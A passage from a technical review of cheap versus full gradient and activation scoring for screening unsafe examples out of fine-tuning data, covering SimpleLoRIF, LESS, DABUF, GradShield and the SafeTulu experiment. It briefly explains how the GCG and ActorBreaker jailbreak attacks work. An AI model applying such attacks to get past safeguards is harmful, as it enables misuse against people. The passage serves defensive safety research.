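| New reference set, features stored | Reference gradients and comparisons |
| New reference set, only scores stored | All candidate gradients and the reference gradients |
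| New training examples | Gradients and comparisons for the new examples |
| New target model, same proxy | None, if the ranking transfers |
| New scoring model | Any warm-up run, all gradients and comparisons |

The first case takes little time. Processing SimpleLoRIF's reference set of 43,469 unsafe answers would take about 23 GPU-minutes at the rate for Tulu 3, compared with eight GPU-hours for the candidates. Xia and colleagues likewise say that the warm-up and gradient stages of LESS run once and can serve many tasks.

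A developer who adds examples to the dataset needs to compute features only for those examples, if the original checkpoints and random matrix have been kept. At the speed of LESS, 10,000 more examples take 1.8 GPU-hours for four checkpoints. If the new data are very different from the old, the warm-up run may no longer represent the dataset, and repeating it means recomputing all the features.

Switching to a new scoring model requires the most computation because none of the stored features can be reused. Moving to a later checkpoint of the same model normally requires the same work, although CDIS can avoid about 70% of the gradient computations by refreshing only the highest-scoring candidates. A proxy compressed from the target, as in IProX, also has to be rebuilt when the target changes. Rebuilding it took five to seven minutes for a 3-billion-parameter model.

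### Scores that need only a forward pass

Some filters compare hidden activations instead of gradients, so they need no backward pass. One is LARF, from *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), which compares each example's activation at a chosen layer with the average activations for harmful answers and for refusals. LARF scored Alpaca with Llama-3.1-8B in half an hour on one A100. The two-sided gradient score from He and colleagues took three hours on four A100s, or 12 GPU-hours, before any projection.

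That is a 24-fold difference in GPU time, but the operation count accounts for a factor of three at most, since computing full gradients takes six operations per parameter per token and a forward pass takes two. The gradient method also used only the first ten tokens of each answer, which should have narrowed the gap. Most of the difference probably comes from handling uncompressed gradients, which take up 16 GB each for an 8-billion-parameter model. Adapters or low-rank factors would avoid much of this overhead.

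A forward pass on a large model can also take more computation than a gradient on a small one. For each token, a forward pass through an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 billion operations, while a gradient on SimpleLoRIF's small model takes about 1.6 billion. Activation methods can reduce computation by stopping the forward pass early. LARF uses the 13th of Llama 3.1's 32 layers, so a program could skip more than half of the pass.

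Choosing the layer takes extra computation once per model. LARF strengthens and weakens each layer from the 11th to the last by 10% and 20%, and counts how often the model then refuses a set of harmless requests. For Llama 3, this requires generating answers to the whole set 84 times. DataShield avoids this by choosing the layer from the model's activations on 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal.

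DataShield's original score compares the dataset's answer with the model's own answer to the same instruction. Generating an answer for every example would take much longer than a forward pass, because the model produces one token at a time. So Zhang and colleagues instead use the activation at the last token of the instruction, which the forward pass over the dataset's answer already computes.

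## How closely do cheap rankings match full scoring?

A shortcut makes screening feasible, but a developer also needs to know whether it removes the same examples as full scoring. A fair test changes only the approximation, so both rankings should come from the same target model at the same checkpoint, with the same candidates, reference set and gradient scaling.

The choice of reference set alone can greatly change a ranking. Jiao and colleagues looked for unsafe training examples by comparing each candidate's gradient with the gradients of known unsafe answers. With the one-billion-parameter Pythia model and one of their datasets, average precision (1 for a perfect ranking) was 0.647 when the reference answers came from the dataset and 0.006 when they were the model's own unsafe responses.

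The test also needs to measure how much full scoring's rankings vary between runs, because a different warm-up sample or a slightly later checkpoint moves some examples up and others down. If two runs of full scoring agree on 85% of the examples to remove, a shortcut that agrees with one of them on 84% matches it almost as well as the other full run does.

A search found no studies that compare a lower-compute safety score with full-parameter scoring on the same target model. Reddy and colleagues, for example, chose SimpleLoRIF's settings using a mathematics test that didn't measure agreement with full scoring.

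A developer could run such a test on a sample by computing full scores for 5,000 random examples, without storing any gradients. At the speed of Jiao and colleagues' chat test with an 8-billion-parameter model, this would take about four to six GPU-hours, depending on how many parameters their gradients covered. About 1,000 of the examples would belong to the top 20%, which is enough to estimate to within about two percentage points the share of them that a shortcut misses.

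### How a correlation of 0.98 can hide errors

Suppose that a developer wants to remove the 4 most dangerous of 20 examples, which full scoring ranks from A to T.

| Ranking | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Full scoring | A B C D | E F G H I J K L M N O P Q R S T |
| Shortcut | A B E F | C D H G J I L K N M P O Q R S T |

Four examples moved two places and ten moved one, so Σd² is 4 × 4 + 10 × 1 = 26. The Spearman correlation is 1 − 6 × 26 / (20 × 399) = 0.98. But of the four examples each filter removes, only two are the same, so C and D enter the training data.

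A filter either keeps or removes each example, so a ranking error affects the result only if it moves an example across the cut-off. Swapping G and H lowers the correlation but leaves the filtered dataset unchanged, while swapping D and E changes which examples are removed. A shortcut could rank 100 examples correctly except that the 12 most dangerous trade places with the next 12. The correlation would still be 0.98, but a filter that removes 12 examples would miss all 12 of the most dangerous ones.

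Errors are usually more evenly spread. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with a Spearman correlation of 0.98, the share of examples the shortcut misses depends on how many the developer removes.

| Share of the data removed | Share of the correct examples missed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 11% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 1% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 25% |

Removing 20% of Tulu 3 with a ranking at this correlation would keep about 20,000 examples that full scoring would remove, and remove about as many that full scoring would keep. Su and colleagues reused gradient features from an earlier checkpoint, and these missed similar shares of the top tenth at similar correlations.

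Overlap can also make a shortcut look worse than it is. If D has a full score of 0.051 and E has 0.050, swapping them hardly matters. Random projection mostly causes swaps of this kind, because its errors are small and unrelated to the content. A proxy model with a different refusal style could give a low score to a whole group of very dangerous examples. The two shortcuts might have the same overlap with full scoring, so a good test would also report the full scores of the examples each one missed.

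### Predicting the effect of retraining

The nearest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who tested LoRIF and several other methods on the same model and data, although the data had nothing to do with safety. They computed the linear datamodeling score (LDS) in four steps:

1. They drew 100 random halves of the training text for GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters.
2. They trained five models on each half and averaged the five models' losses on each of 487 other passages.
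3. For each passage, they predicted the effect of each half by adding up the scores of the examples in it.
4. They computed the Spearman correlation between the 100 predictions and the 100 actual results, then averaged it over the passages.

For example, suppose examples A, B, C and D have scores of 3, 1, 0 and −1 for some passage. The predictions for the halves AB, AD, BC and CD are 4, 2, 1 and −1. If the models trained on these halves have losses of 2.0, 2.3, 2.2 and 2.6, the method has put AD and BC in the wrong order, and the correlation is 0.8.

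| Method | LDS | Time to score all 487 passages |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 20 hours |
| LoRIF's projection without factorization | 0.388 | 26 minutes |
| LoRIF with 32 factor pairs | 0.343 | 4.8 minutes |
| LoGra | 0.312 | 3.5 minutes |
| Projected gradients, no curvature correction | 0.058 | 3.5 minutes |
| Hidden-state similarity | 0.010 | 0.15 seconds |

The times exclude preparation, such as computing and storing the gradients. Hidden-state similarity is the cosine between two examples' activations at the last token, so it uses no gradients.

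EK-FAC is the closest of these methods to full scoring because it uses uncompressed gradients. Projection alone barely lowered the LDS, and the difference between 0.394 and 0.388 is well within the margin of error of about 0.012 on each figure. With factorization added, the LDS was 13% below EK-FAC's, and with LoGra's smaller projection it was 21% below. However, EK-FAC also corrects for curvature, which most safety scores don't. Li and colleagues didn't test uncompressed gradients without this correction, so their results don't show how much accuracy a safety score without it loses through compression.

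Even EK-FAC's LDS is far below 1. Part of the gap comes from randomness in training, which averaging over five models doesn't fully remove. The LDS doesn't compare the methods' rankings with each other.

In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues removed one example at a time, which is closer to what a safety score is meant to predict. They chose 50 of 1,024 training examples at random and trained models leaving out each one in turn. They repeated this with 50 random seeds to average out noise, which required 2,550 training runs. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGra. They also averaged the influence scores over the seeds, so scores from a single run, which is all a screener normally has, might be less accurate.

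Li and colleagues also tested removing the highest-ranked examples together, as a filter does. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. Deleting the top 1% of examples for a passage raised its perplexity by 2.87 with LoRIF's ranking and 2.77 with LoGra's. The test covered only ten passages, so the difference could be chance. LoRIF's higher LDS therefore did not clearly increase the effect of removing a small part of the data.

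### Finding unsafe examples among ordinary ones

Jiao and colleagues' benchmark, DATE-LM, uses safety data, but it compares each ranking with labels rather than with full scoring. Their chat test has three versions, each with 66 to 97 unsafe examples from a different source added to 10,000 ordinary ones. The reference sets contain 10 to 30 other unsafe examples from the same sources.

These tests measured average precision. For each unsafe example, this metric takes the share of unsafe examples among those ranked from first place down to that example, then averages these shares. If the only two unsafe examples are in first and fourth place, the shares are 1 and 0.5, and the average precision is 0.75. A random ranking would score less than 0.01 in these tests.

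Average precision is stricter than AUC when unsafe examples are rare. If 100 ordinary examples rank above all 100 unsafe ones and the other 9,900 rank below them, a developer who removes the top 100 removes nothing unsafe. The AUC is still 0.99, but the average precision is only 0.31.

The table gives averages over the three tests. For the columns marked "with refusals", Jiao and colleagues also added 66 to 121 examples in which the answer refuses a harmful request.

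| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, with refusals | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B, with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state similarity | 0.989 | 0.585 | 0.759 | 0.597 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 | 0.695 | 0.481 |
| Plain gradients, cosine | 0.567 | 0.442 | 0.686 | 0.510 |
| Plain gradients, inner product | 0.371 | 0.234 | 0.550 | 0.302 |
| EK-FAC | Not run | Not run | 0.609 | 0.334 |

It isn't clear whether any row uses full scoring. Jiao and colleagues say the plain scores use "full gradients", but they fine-tuned the models with rank-8 LoRA adapters and don't state whether the gradients also cover the frozen weights. "Full" may only mean that they didn't project the gradients.

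The comparison between LESS and plain cosines doesn't isolate projection either, because LESS also applies the Adam conversion. With the 8-billion-parameter model, LESS did better on average than plain cosines when the data contained no refusals, and worse when it did. Scores also varied widely between sources. With refusals present, LESS scored 0.744 on one source and 0.114 on another.

Scaling the gradients to length one helped more than correcting for curvature with EK-FAC. With the smaller Llama, EK-FAC raised the score of plain inner products from 0.550 to 0.609, while cosines reached 0.686 without any correction. This is some evidence that a cosine-based safety score needs the correction less than LoRIF's test suggests.

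Refusals lowered every score because they resemble unsafe examples in topic and often in wording. All these scores used only unsafe references. The two-sided score might handle refusals better, but Jiao and colleagues didn't test it. WildGuard, a classifier that reads only the text, fell slightly, from 0.827 to 0.817.

WildGuard did well on this task because the unsafe examples were openly harmful, so a text filter could recognize them. Hidden states may do well for the same reason, and their near-perfect score doesn't mean they would find harmless-looking examples that weaken refusals, such as a list of money-saving tips. Finding such examples is the main purpose of gradient-based screening.

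### The case against full scoring as the standard

Matching full scoring closely is of little use if full scoring is often wrong. Hu and colleagues derive GradShield's score as an estimate of the harm an example does during fine-tuning, with an error of order nη² for n training steps and a learning rate of η. The estimate is proportional to η, so the possible relative error grows in proportion to nη.

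In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue that gradient methods mostly fail in practice. They fine-tuned two chat models on 20 harmful examples mixed with 20, 60 or 230 harmless ones. They used the gradients of LoRA adapters to trace the models' harmful responses back to the training data. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, given as the share of the 20 harmful examples that each method ranked in its top 20.

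| Harmless examples | Chance | Plain gradients, inner product | DataInf (with curvature) | Hidden-state similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 65.4% | 58.8% | 97.9% |
| 60 | 25% | 32.8% | 24.0% | 49.7% |
| 230 | 8% | 13.4% | 13.6% | 51.3% |

The gradient methods did little better than chance. Methods using hidden states did much better on Llama, but on the other model, Mistral-7B, they found only 16.1% of the harmful examples in the largest mixture.

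In one case, the gradient method DataInf traced step-by-step instructions for insider trading to an Alpaca answer listing ways to recycle paper. The Llama model answered 0.48% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless examples alone, compared with 90.48% after fine-tuning on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples, so the harmful examples must have caused nearly all the damage. Wrong labels therefore explain little here, although some "harmless" labels could be wrong, since He and colleagues' results suggest that lists like the recycling answer might weaken refusals.

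Li, Zhao and colleagues give three reasons for the failures:

- Approximations of the inverse Hessian are inaccurate. This doesn't affect a safety score that omits the curvature correction.
- Influence functions assume that training has converged, which is uncertain in fine-tuning. The first-order argument behind the safety score doesn't need this assumption.
- Changes in parameters don't necessarily lead to corresponding changes in behaviour. This does affect safety scores, since training can make a harmful answer thousands of times more likely and still leave it far less likely than a refusal.

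Data selection research gives some evidence for the third problem. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) made three rankings of about 198,000 instruction examples by similarity to a task, using LESS features, hidden states and a separate text encoder. It divided each ranking into ten bands and trained Llama-2-7B on 500 examples from each band. With LESS, the loss on the reference examples rose steadily from the closest band to the farthest. The other two rankings had little consistent relation to the loss.

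But lower loss didn't always mean better performance. On four of the five tasks, training on the examples the text encoder ranked closest produced a better model than training on those LESS ranked closest, even though the loss was much higher. When Nayak and colleagues split LESS's closest band into ten smaller ones, the loss still followed the ranking, but performance hardly changed. If safety data behave the same way, swaps near the cut-off may do little harm.

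Scoring with the target model also wasn't consistently best. Llama-3.2-3B selected better data for Llama-2-7B than Llama-2-7B did on three of the five tasks. SmolLM, with 135 million parameters, matched or beat random selection on every task and sometimes beat the target model's own selection. But a Pythia model of similar size was no better than random on several tasks, so when a proxy model's ranking differs from the target model's, it may be better or worse.

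### The case for keeping it

Nayak and colleagues also found that gradient scores predict changes in loss, and no other scores in their study did so reliably. Li and colleagues got a similar result with GPT-2 small, where hidden-state similarity had almost no relation to the effects of retraining. Hidden-state similarity may be good at finding examples that look like a harmful answer without showing which examples caused the model to give it.

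The poor results of Li, Zhao and colleagues may also come partly from their scoring method. They used unscaled inner products, which did much worse than cosines in Jiao and colleagues' tests. They also scored examples with models that had already trained on them. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, cite earlier work showing that examples a model predicts confidently have small gradients, which makes their influence look smaller than it is. The 20 harmful examples could therefore get low scores if the model had learned them well. Screening data before fine-tuning would mostly avoid this problem.

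Two other defences of influence functions give less support for using them in a safety filter. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters and found its estimates competitive with those of iterative methods that need much more compute. This shows that an approximation can reproduce the influence formula, but it doesn't show that the formula predicts behaviour. Schoenegger and Roth also describe an argument that influence functions measure something different from the effect of retraining. The estimates agree better with the effect of removing an example when the new model's predictions have to stay close to the old one's. But a developer needs to know what ordinary fine-tuning will do, even when it changes the model a great deal.

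High scores can also have causes unrelated to the reference answers. Schoenegger and Roth note that influence functions often give the same few outliers high scores for many different queries. In their own tests, the highest-scoring examples often explained a model's answer less well than random examples did. They selected at most 25 examples, so the problem may be smaller for a filter that removes a fifth of a dataset.

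Full scoring is more useful for checking a shortcut than for deciding which examples are dangerous. When the two methods disagree, a developer can train one model without the examples that only full scoring removes and another without an equal number that only the shortcut removes, then compare how often each model answers harmful requests. Counting how many labeled unsafe examples each method finds can't replace this test. In Jiao and colleagues' experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, hidden states found far more of the unsafe examples than LESS did, but removing the top 30 examples chosen by LESS produced a safer model.

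## Are models safer after training on cheaply screened data?

A filter that uses a low-compute ranking can remove the examples that reduce safety even if its ranking differs greatly from full scoring. Suppose that 2,000 of a million examples cause nearly all the loss of safety, and that two filters each remove 200,000 examples. If both remove those 2,000, the trained models should be about equally safe, even if the filters disagree about most of the other examples. The direct way to compare the filters is to train a model on each filtered dataset and measure how often it answers harmful requests.

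### The SafeTulu experiment

Reddy and colleagues ran the largest such test in October 2026. They used SimpleLoRIF and the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 to compare each example in Tulu 3 with 43,469 unsafe answers from SafeRLHF, a dataset of answers labelled safe or unsafe. They removed the highest-scoring 20%, about 188,000 examples, and called the rest SafeTulu.

They then trained four other models on SafeTulu and on the full dataset. For comparison, they also trained the models on three datasets, each with a different 20% removed. The first lacked a random 20%. The second lacked the examples that a language model, Qwen 3 8B, had rated least safe on a scale from 0 to 5. The third lacked the examples with the highest two-sided scores, computed by the method of He and colleagues. They trained each model on each dataset three times, with different random seeds.

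The main test used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that needs access to the model's parameters. GCG appends 20 exclamation marks to a harmful request, then replaces them step by step with tokens that make the model more likely to begin its response by agreeing. Reddy and colleagues ran 500 steps for each request and used a classifier to judge the responses. The table gives the ASR in per cent, with standard errors in brackets.

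| Model | Full Tulu 3 | Random removal | LLM judge | Two-sided score | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.7 (0.7) | 52.0 (2.1) | 47.3 (1.2) | 46.3 (2.6) | 37.0 (1.5) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 (1.5) | 40.0 (0.6) | 39.0 (1.6) | 35.3 (2.0) | 30.3 (0.3) |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 (0.3) | 48.0 (1.0) | 46.3 (2.3) | 49.0 (1.2) | 41.3 (2.4) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 (0.3) | 9.7 (0.7) | 8.7 (0.7) | 9.3 (0.7) | 7.0 (0.6) |

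SafeTulu gave the lowest ASR for every model. The paper's headline reduction of "up to 22%" is relative. Qwen's ASR fell by 10.7 percentage points from 47.7%, a 22% reduction. The relative reduction was 20% for the small Llama and 14% for Olmo. The headline figure doesn't include the 8-billion-parameter Llama, whose ASR fell by 40% in relative terms but only 4.7 points. Removing random examples also lowered that model's ASR by two points, so part of its improvement may be unrelated to the ranking.

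The second test, ActorBreaker, spreads an attack over several turns of conversation. Another language model lists people, organizations and documents connected with a harmful request, then asks harmless-looking questions about them that gradually lead to the request. The attack counts as successful if any response is unsafe.

| Model | Full Tulu 3 | Best of the three other filters | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|
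| Qwen3 1.7B | 43.0 (4.4) | 39.7 (0.9) | 36.3 (1.2) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 42.7 (0.7) | 41.7 (0.3) | 39.7 (0.3) |
| Olmo 2 1B | 47.0 (1.2) | 45.7 (0.3) | 43.3 (1.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.7 (1.5) | 41.3 (0.9) | 37.7 (2.3) |

These reductions are smaller, only about 1.5 standard errors for Qwen and the larger Llama, but SafeTulu again had the lowest ASR of the five datasets for all four models. If the datasets were equally good and the results independent, this would happen by chance about once in 625 times. The larger Llama still gave an unsafe response in 38% of these attacks, so its 7% ASR under GCG doesn't mean it is hard to misuse.

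A model can also get a low ASR by refusing too much. Reddy and colleagues checked this with ORBench, which contains harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse. SafeTulu changed the refusal rate by −3.8 to +1.6 points compared with training on the full dataset, so excessive refusal doesn't explain the gains. Scores on knowledge, mathematics, programming and medicine mostly stayed close to those from the full dataset.

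Reddy and colleagues don't report the models' ASR before fine-tuning. Their results therefore show that SafeTulu produces safer models than Tulu 3 does, but not how much of the damage from fine-tuning it prevents.

### How much data to remove

The LLM judge was probably a weaker competitor than it seems. It gave whole-number ratings, and Reddy and colleagues broke ties at random. The judge's filter removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of the examples in each of seven parts of Tulu 3, on subjects as different as mathematics, code and tables. The simplest explanation is that nearly all the examples in these parts had the same rating, presumably 0, and that the filter chose among them at random. If so, the judge flagged only about 5% of Tulu 3, and most of the examples its filter removed were chosen at random.

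Tests with different amounts of data removed support this explanation. The table gives the ASR of Llama 3.2 1B under GCG.

| Share removed | Gradient filter | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0 (1.5) | 38.0 (1.5) |
| 5% | 35.0 (1.5) | 36.3 (1.9) |
| 10% | 33.7 (1.2) | 35.0 (1.5) |
| 20% | 30.3 (0.3) | 39.0 (1.6) |
| 40% | 39.0 (0.6) | 43.0 (2.5) |

The two filters performed about equally well at 5% and 10%. The gradient filter was clearly better only at 20%, where the judge had probably run out of examples to flag. This is still an advantage, because gradient scores can rank examples that a judge rates as harmless.

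Removing 40% undid the gain. Reddy and colleagues suggest that a filter eventually starts removing data that support safety. If the number of training steps stayed the same, the model also saw each remaining example more often, which may have contributed. Removing a random 40% would help separate these explanations, but they didn't test that.

GradShield sets its cut-off from the distribution of scores rather than removing a fixed percentage of examples. Hu and colleagues fit either one or two normal distributions to the scores. If one fits well enough, they remove every example that scores more than two standard deviations above the mean. If two fit much better, they set the cut-off between the two groups. They then train the model, test its safety and usefulness, and move the cut-off if the model fails either test. In a dataset where half of the examples were openly harmful, the model's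 attack success rate was 26% with the first cut-off and 1% with the second. Each new cut-off requires another training run, which would take much more compute for Tulu 3 than for their datasets of about 1,000 examples.

### Refusals among the removed examples

SafeTulu also lacks many examples that were meant to make models safer. The gradient filter removed 39% of WildJailbreak and 41% of WildGuardMix, two parts of Tulu 3 used for safety training, which is about twice the overall removal rate. For example, it removed a one-sentence refusal of a request about illegal pornography, but kept a longer response that refused a request about dogfighting and offered to discuss positive and legal activities with dogs instead.

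This probably happened because the reference set contained only unsafe answers, which refusals resemble. Refusals caused the same problem in the gradient scores that Jiao and colleagues tested. The LLM judge, which read the request as well as the answer, removed similar shares of both parts of the data.

The trained models still became safer, so either enough refusals remained or removing the other examples helped more than losing refusals hurt. The loss of refusals could also help explain why removing 40% of the data failed. If the filter kept removing safety examples at twice the overall rate, it would have removed about 80% of them. Exempting refusals from removal might improve on SafeTulu's results, but Reddy and colleagues didn't try this.

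### What the comparison with the two-sided score can show

SafeTulu did better than the two-sided score for every model under both attacks. Under GCG, it led by 2.3 to 9.3 points, more than two standard errors each time. But this doesn't show that SimpleLoRIF's compressed gradients are as good as full ones, because the two filters also used different references. SimpleLoRIF used only unsafe answers and grouped them into clusters, while the two-sided filter also used safe answers and didn't group the unsafe ones.

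Clustering can change the ranking even when the gradients are identical. Suppose two kinds of harm have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their average points in the direction (1, 1). A candidate with gradient (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.71 with the average but 1 with the first cluster. A candidate with gradient (1, 1) has a cosine of 1 with the average but only 0.71 with either cluster. Scoring against the average therefore ranks these candidates in the opposite order from scoring against the clusters. Reddy and colleagues also don't say which model or compression they used for the two-sided score, so SafeTulu's advantage could come from the references, the gradients or both.

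The experiment did not include scoring the data with gradients from the target models themselves, so it can't show how much safety was gained or lost by using the small scoring model instead. Qwen3 1.7B, the scoring model's closest relative, had the largest fall in percentage points, but the larger Llama had the largest relative fall, so the results show no clear advantage for models from the same family. The largest target had eight billion parameters, about 13 times as many as the scoring model. It is unknown whether the ranking would work for a target hundreds of times larger than the scoring model.

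### Noisy long answers

Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, tested a shortcut that uses the target model's own gradients. Their method, DABUF, takes adapter gradients and projects them to 8,192 numbers, as LESS does. They mixed 41,573 ordinary chat examples with more than 120 safe answers to unsafe requests and either 97 unsafe examples from ToxicChat or 65 from XSTest-Response. They trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on the mixtures and scored the data with the final checkpoint. DABUF therefore needs a complete training run before it can screen anything, so its shortcut mainly saves storage.

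The trained model's own unsafe responses worked poorly as a reference. Long responses consist mostly of ordinary words, and adding up the gradients of all the words obscures the useful ones. When Pan and colleagues used the gradient of a single word as the reference, words such as "and" and "the" gave an average precision of at most 0.07, while words such as "poison" and "weapon" gave between 0.13 and 0.27.

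DABUF uses unsafe examples from the training data as its reference set instead of the responses. Llama Guard flags fewer than 200 candidates, and people check them and keep those they confirm as unsafe. For Llama, this raised average precision from 0.05 to 0.52 on ToxicChat and from 0.35 to 0.74 on XSTest-Response. These figures may be somewhat too high if the confirmed examples stayed in the dataset during scoring, because each would have been compared partly with itself. Pan and colleagues don't say whether they were removed.

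WildGuard had lower average precision on ToxicChat (0.45) but higher on XSTest-Response (0.86). Pan and colleagues then removed each method's top 100 examples and retrained the models. The table gives the resulting ASR in per cent.

| Training data | Llama, ToxicChat | Llama, XSTest | Gemma, ToxicChat | Gemma, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats only | 67 | 0 | 83 | 70 |
| Whole mixture | 93 | 50 | 90 | 100 |
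| Mixture without Llama Guard's top 100 | 90 | 50 | 90 | 30 |
| Mixture without WildGuard's top 100 | 90 | 15 | 80 | 20 |
| Mixture without DABUF's top 100 | 87 | 5 | 67 | 15 |

DABUF gave the lowest ASR of the three filters in every column, including the XSTest-Response columns, where WildGuard had detected more. The differences are uncertain because the tests had only 30 requests for ToxicChat and 20 for XSTest-Response. The difference between 87% and 90%, for instance, is one response.

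On XSTest-Response, Llama Guard's top 100 and DABUF's top 100 for Llama each contained 57 unsafe examples. Yet the model retrained without Llama Guard's list gave 10 unsafe responses, and the model retrained without DABUF's list gave 1. This difference is harder to dismiss as noise in the test. The unsafe examples that Llama Guard missed may have been more influential, or Llama Guard may have removed more of the safe answers. The two training runs may also have differed by chance.

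Gemma's ASR on XSTest-Response was 15% after training on the filtered mixture, compared with 70% after training on ordinary chats alone. This is probably because the filtered mixture still contained many of the safe answers to unsafe requests that Pan and colleagues had added, and the ordinary chats contained none of them.

### Removing 30 examples

Jiao and colleagues ran a similar test with the chat data from DATE-LM, where each mixture contains 66 to 97 unsafe examples. They removed the 30 highest-ranked examples and retrained three models, comparing LESS with WildGuard and two other methods. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

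| Model | Unsafe examples from | Whole mixture | Ordinary chats only | WildGuard's top 30 removed | LESS's top 30 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | ToxicChat | 9.3 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| Pythia-1B | XSTest-Response | 74.0 | 62.0 | 80.0 | 58.0 |
| Pythia-1B | JailbreakBench | 38.7 | 33.3 | 48.0 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | ToxicChat | 17.3 | 11.3 | 17.3 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | XSTest-Response | 68.0 | 52.0 | 66.0 | 54.0 |
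| Llama-3.2-1B | JailbreakBench | 52.7 | 47.3 | 49.3 | 47.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ToxicChat | 40.7 | 32.0 | 27.3 | 22.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | XSTest-Response | 86.0 | 62.0 | 86.0 | 72.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | JailbreakBench | 60.0 | 56.0 | 58.7 | 55.3 |

LESS gave the lowest ASR of the four methods in all nine rows, although WildGuard had a higher average precision in seven of them. A classifier like WildGuard ranks the most openly harmful examples first, and these may not be the ones that change the model most. When a developer removes only 30 of 66 or more unsafe examples, which ones they remove matters as much as being able to find them all.

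Individual rows are unreliable, however. In four of them, the model retrained without LESS's top 30 examples had a lower ASR than the model trained on ordinary chats alone, even though its data still contained at least 36 unsafe examples. LESS may have removed some harmful examples from the ordinary chats, but chance is at least as likely an explanation. On JailbreakBench, Pythia had a higher ASR when retrained without LESS's top 30 than when trained on the whole mixture.

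LESS may also have had an unfair advantage, because the tests may have reused the requests in its reference sets. The percentages are consistent with tests of only 10 requests for XSTest-Response and 30 for each of the others, with five responses per request, and the reference sets were the same sizes. In that case, LESS was searching for the examples most relevant to the test requests, while WildGuard had no information about them.

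### Whether the target's own gradients work better

DABUF and LESS used compressed gradients from the target model, while SafeTulu used compressed gradients from a much smaller model. All three made models safer in most tests, so a useful filter doesn't need uncompressed gradients. But the experiments don't show that these methods work as well as scoring data with the target model's uncompressed gradients, because none compared copies of the same model trained on data screened each way.

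Zhang and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how well less compressed scoring can work. They scored 10,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly with the two-sided score, using gradients over the first ten answer tokens, and removed the highest-scoring 20%. They did the same with two filters based on hidden activations, LARF and their own DataShield. The table shows the ASR on DirectHarm4 as a percentage.

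| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | No filter | Two-sided gradient score | LARF | DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 11.0 | 61.8 | 52.0 | 39.5 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 11.0 | 80.5 | 71.5 | 50.3 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 12.8 | 23.8 | 17.8 | 15.0 | 14.3 |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.5 | 61.8 | 60.3 | 34.8 | 26.8 |

The gradient filter lowered the ASR by a relative 2% to 25%, which is no more than SafeTulu achieved with a small proxy. The datasets and attacks differ too much for a direct comparison, but using the target model's own gradients doesn't guarantee a large improvement. The two activation filters lowered the ASR more and needed only forward passes. But in three of the four rows, even the best filter left the model with more than twice its original ASR.

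*Concept Influence* (2026) compares ways of tracing misaligned behaviour to training data. It finds that simple activation-based methods perform well when the fine-tuning data and the test cover similar subjects, but that gradient methods are more robust overall, though they need much more compute. Activation filters may therefore work well for ordinary instruction data but less well for indirect harms such as insecure code.

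GradShield's results with the target's own gradients were far better. When Hu and colleagues mixed 100 openly harmful examples with 1,000 dialogue summaries, the filter reduced the ASR of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 98% to 1% and left three other models at 1% or less. But this task is easier than screening Tulu 3, because nearly all the damage comes from a distinct group of examples with clearly higher scores. Filtering with Llama Guard also worked well, giving an ASR of 7%.

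Another experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests that effective filtering depends on the scoring model's safety. They scored a dataset with successive checkpoints of a model being trained on harmful data, then trained fresh models on the examples each checkpoint's filter kept. As the scoring model became more harmful, so did the fresh models. Checkpoints trained only on harmless data continued to filter well. A small proxy that rarely refuses harmful requests could fail in the same way, and so could a target model whose warm-up sample contains many harmful examples.

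Shortcuts could be compared directly with full scoring on a model as small as Qwen3 1.7B, though the training runs would take more computation than the scoring. With three runs per dataset, differences in Reddy and colleagues' GCG results had a standard error of about two points, so only differences of about four points or more could be distinguished from chance. Detecting a two-point difference between the proxy's filter and the target's would take about 12 runs with each filter.
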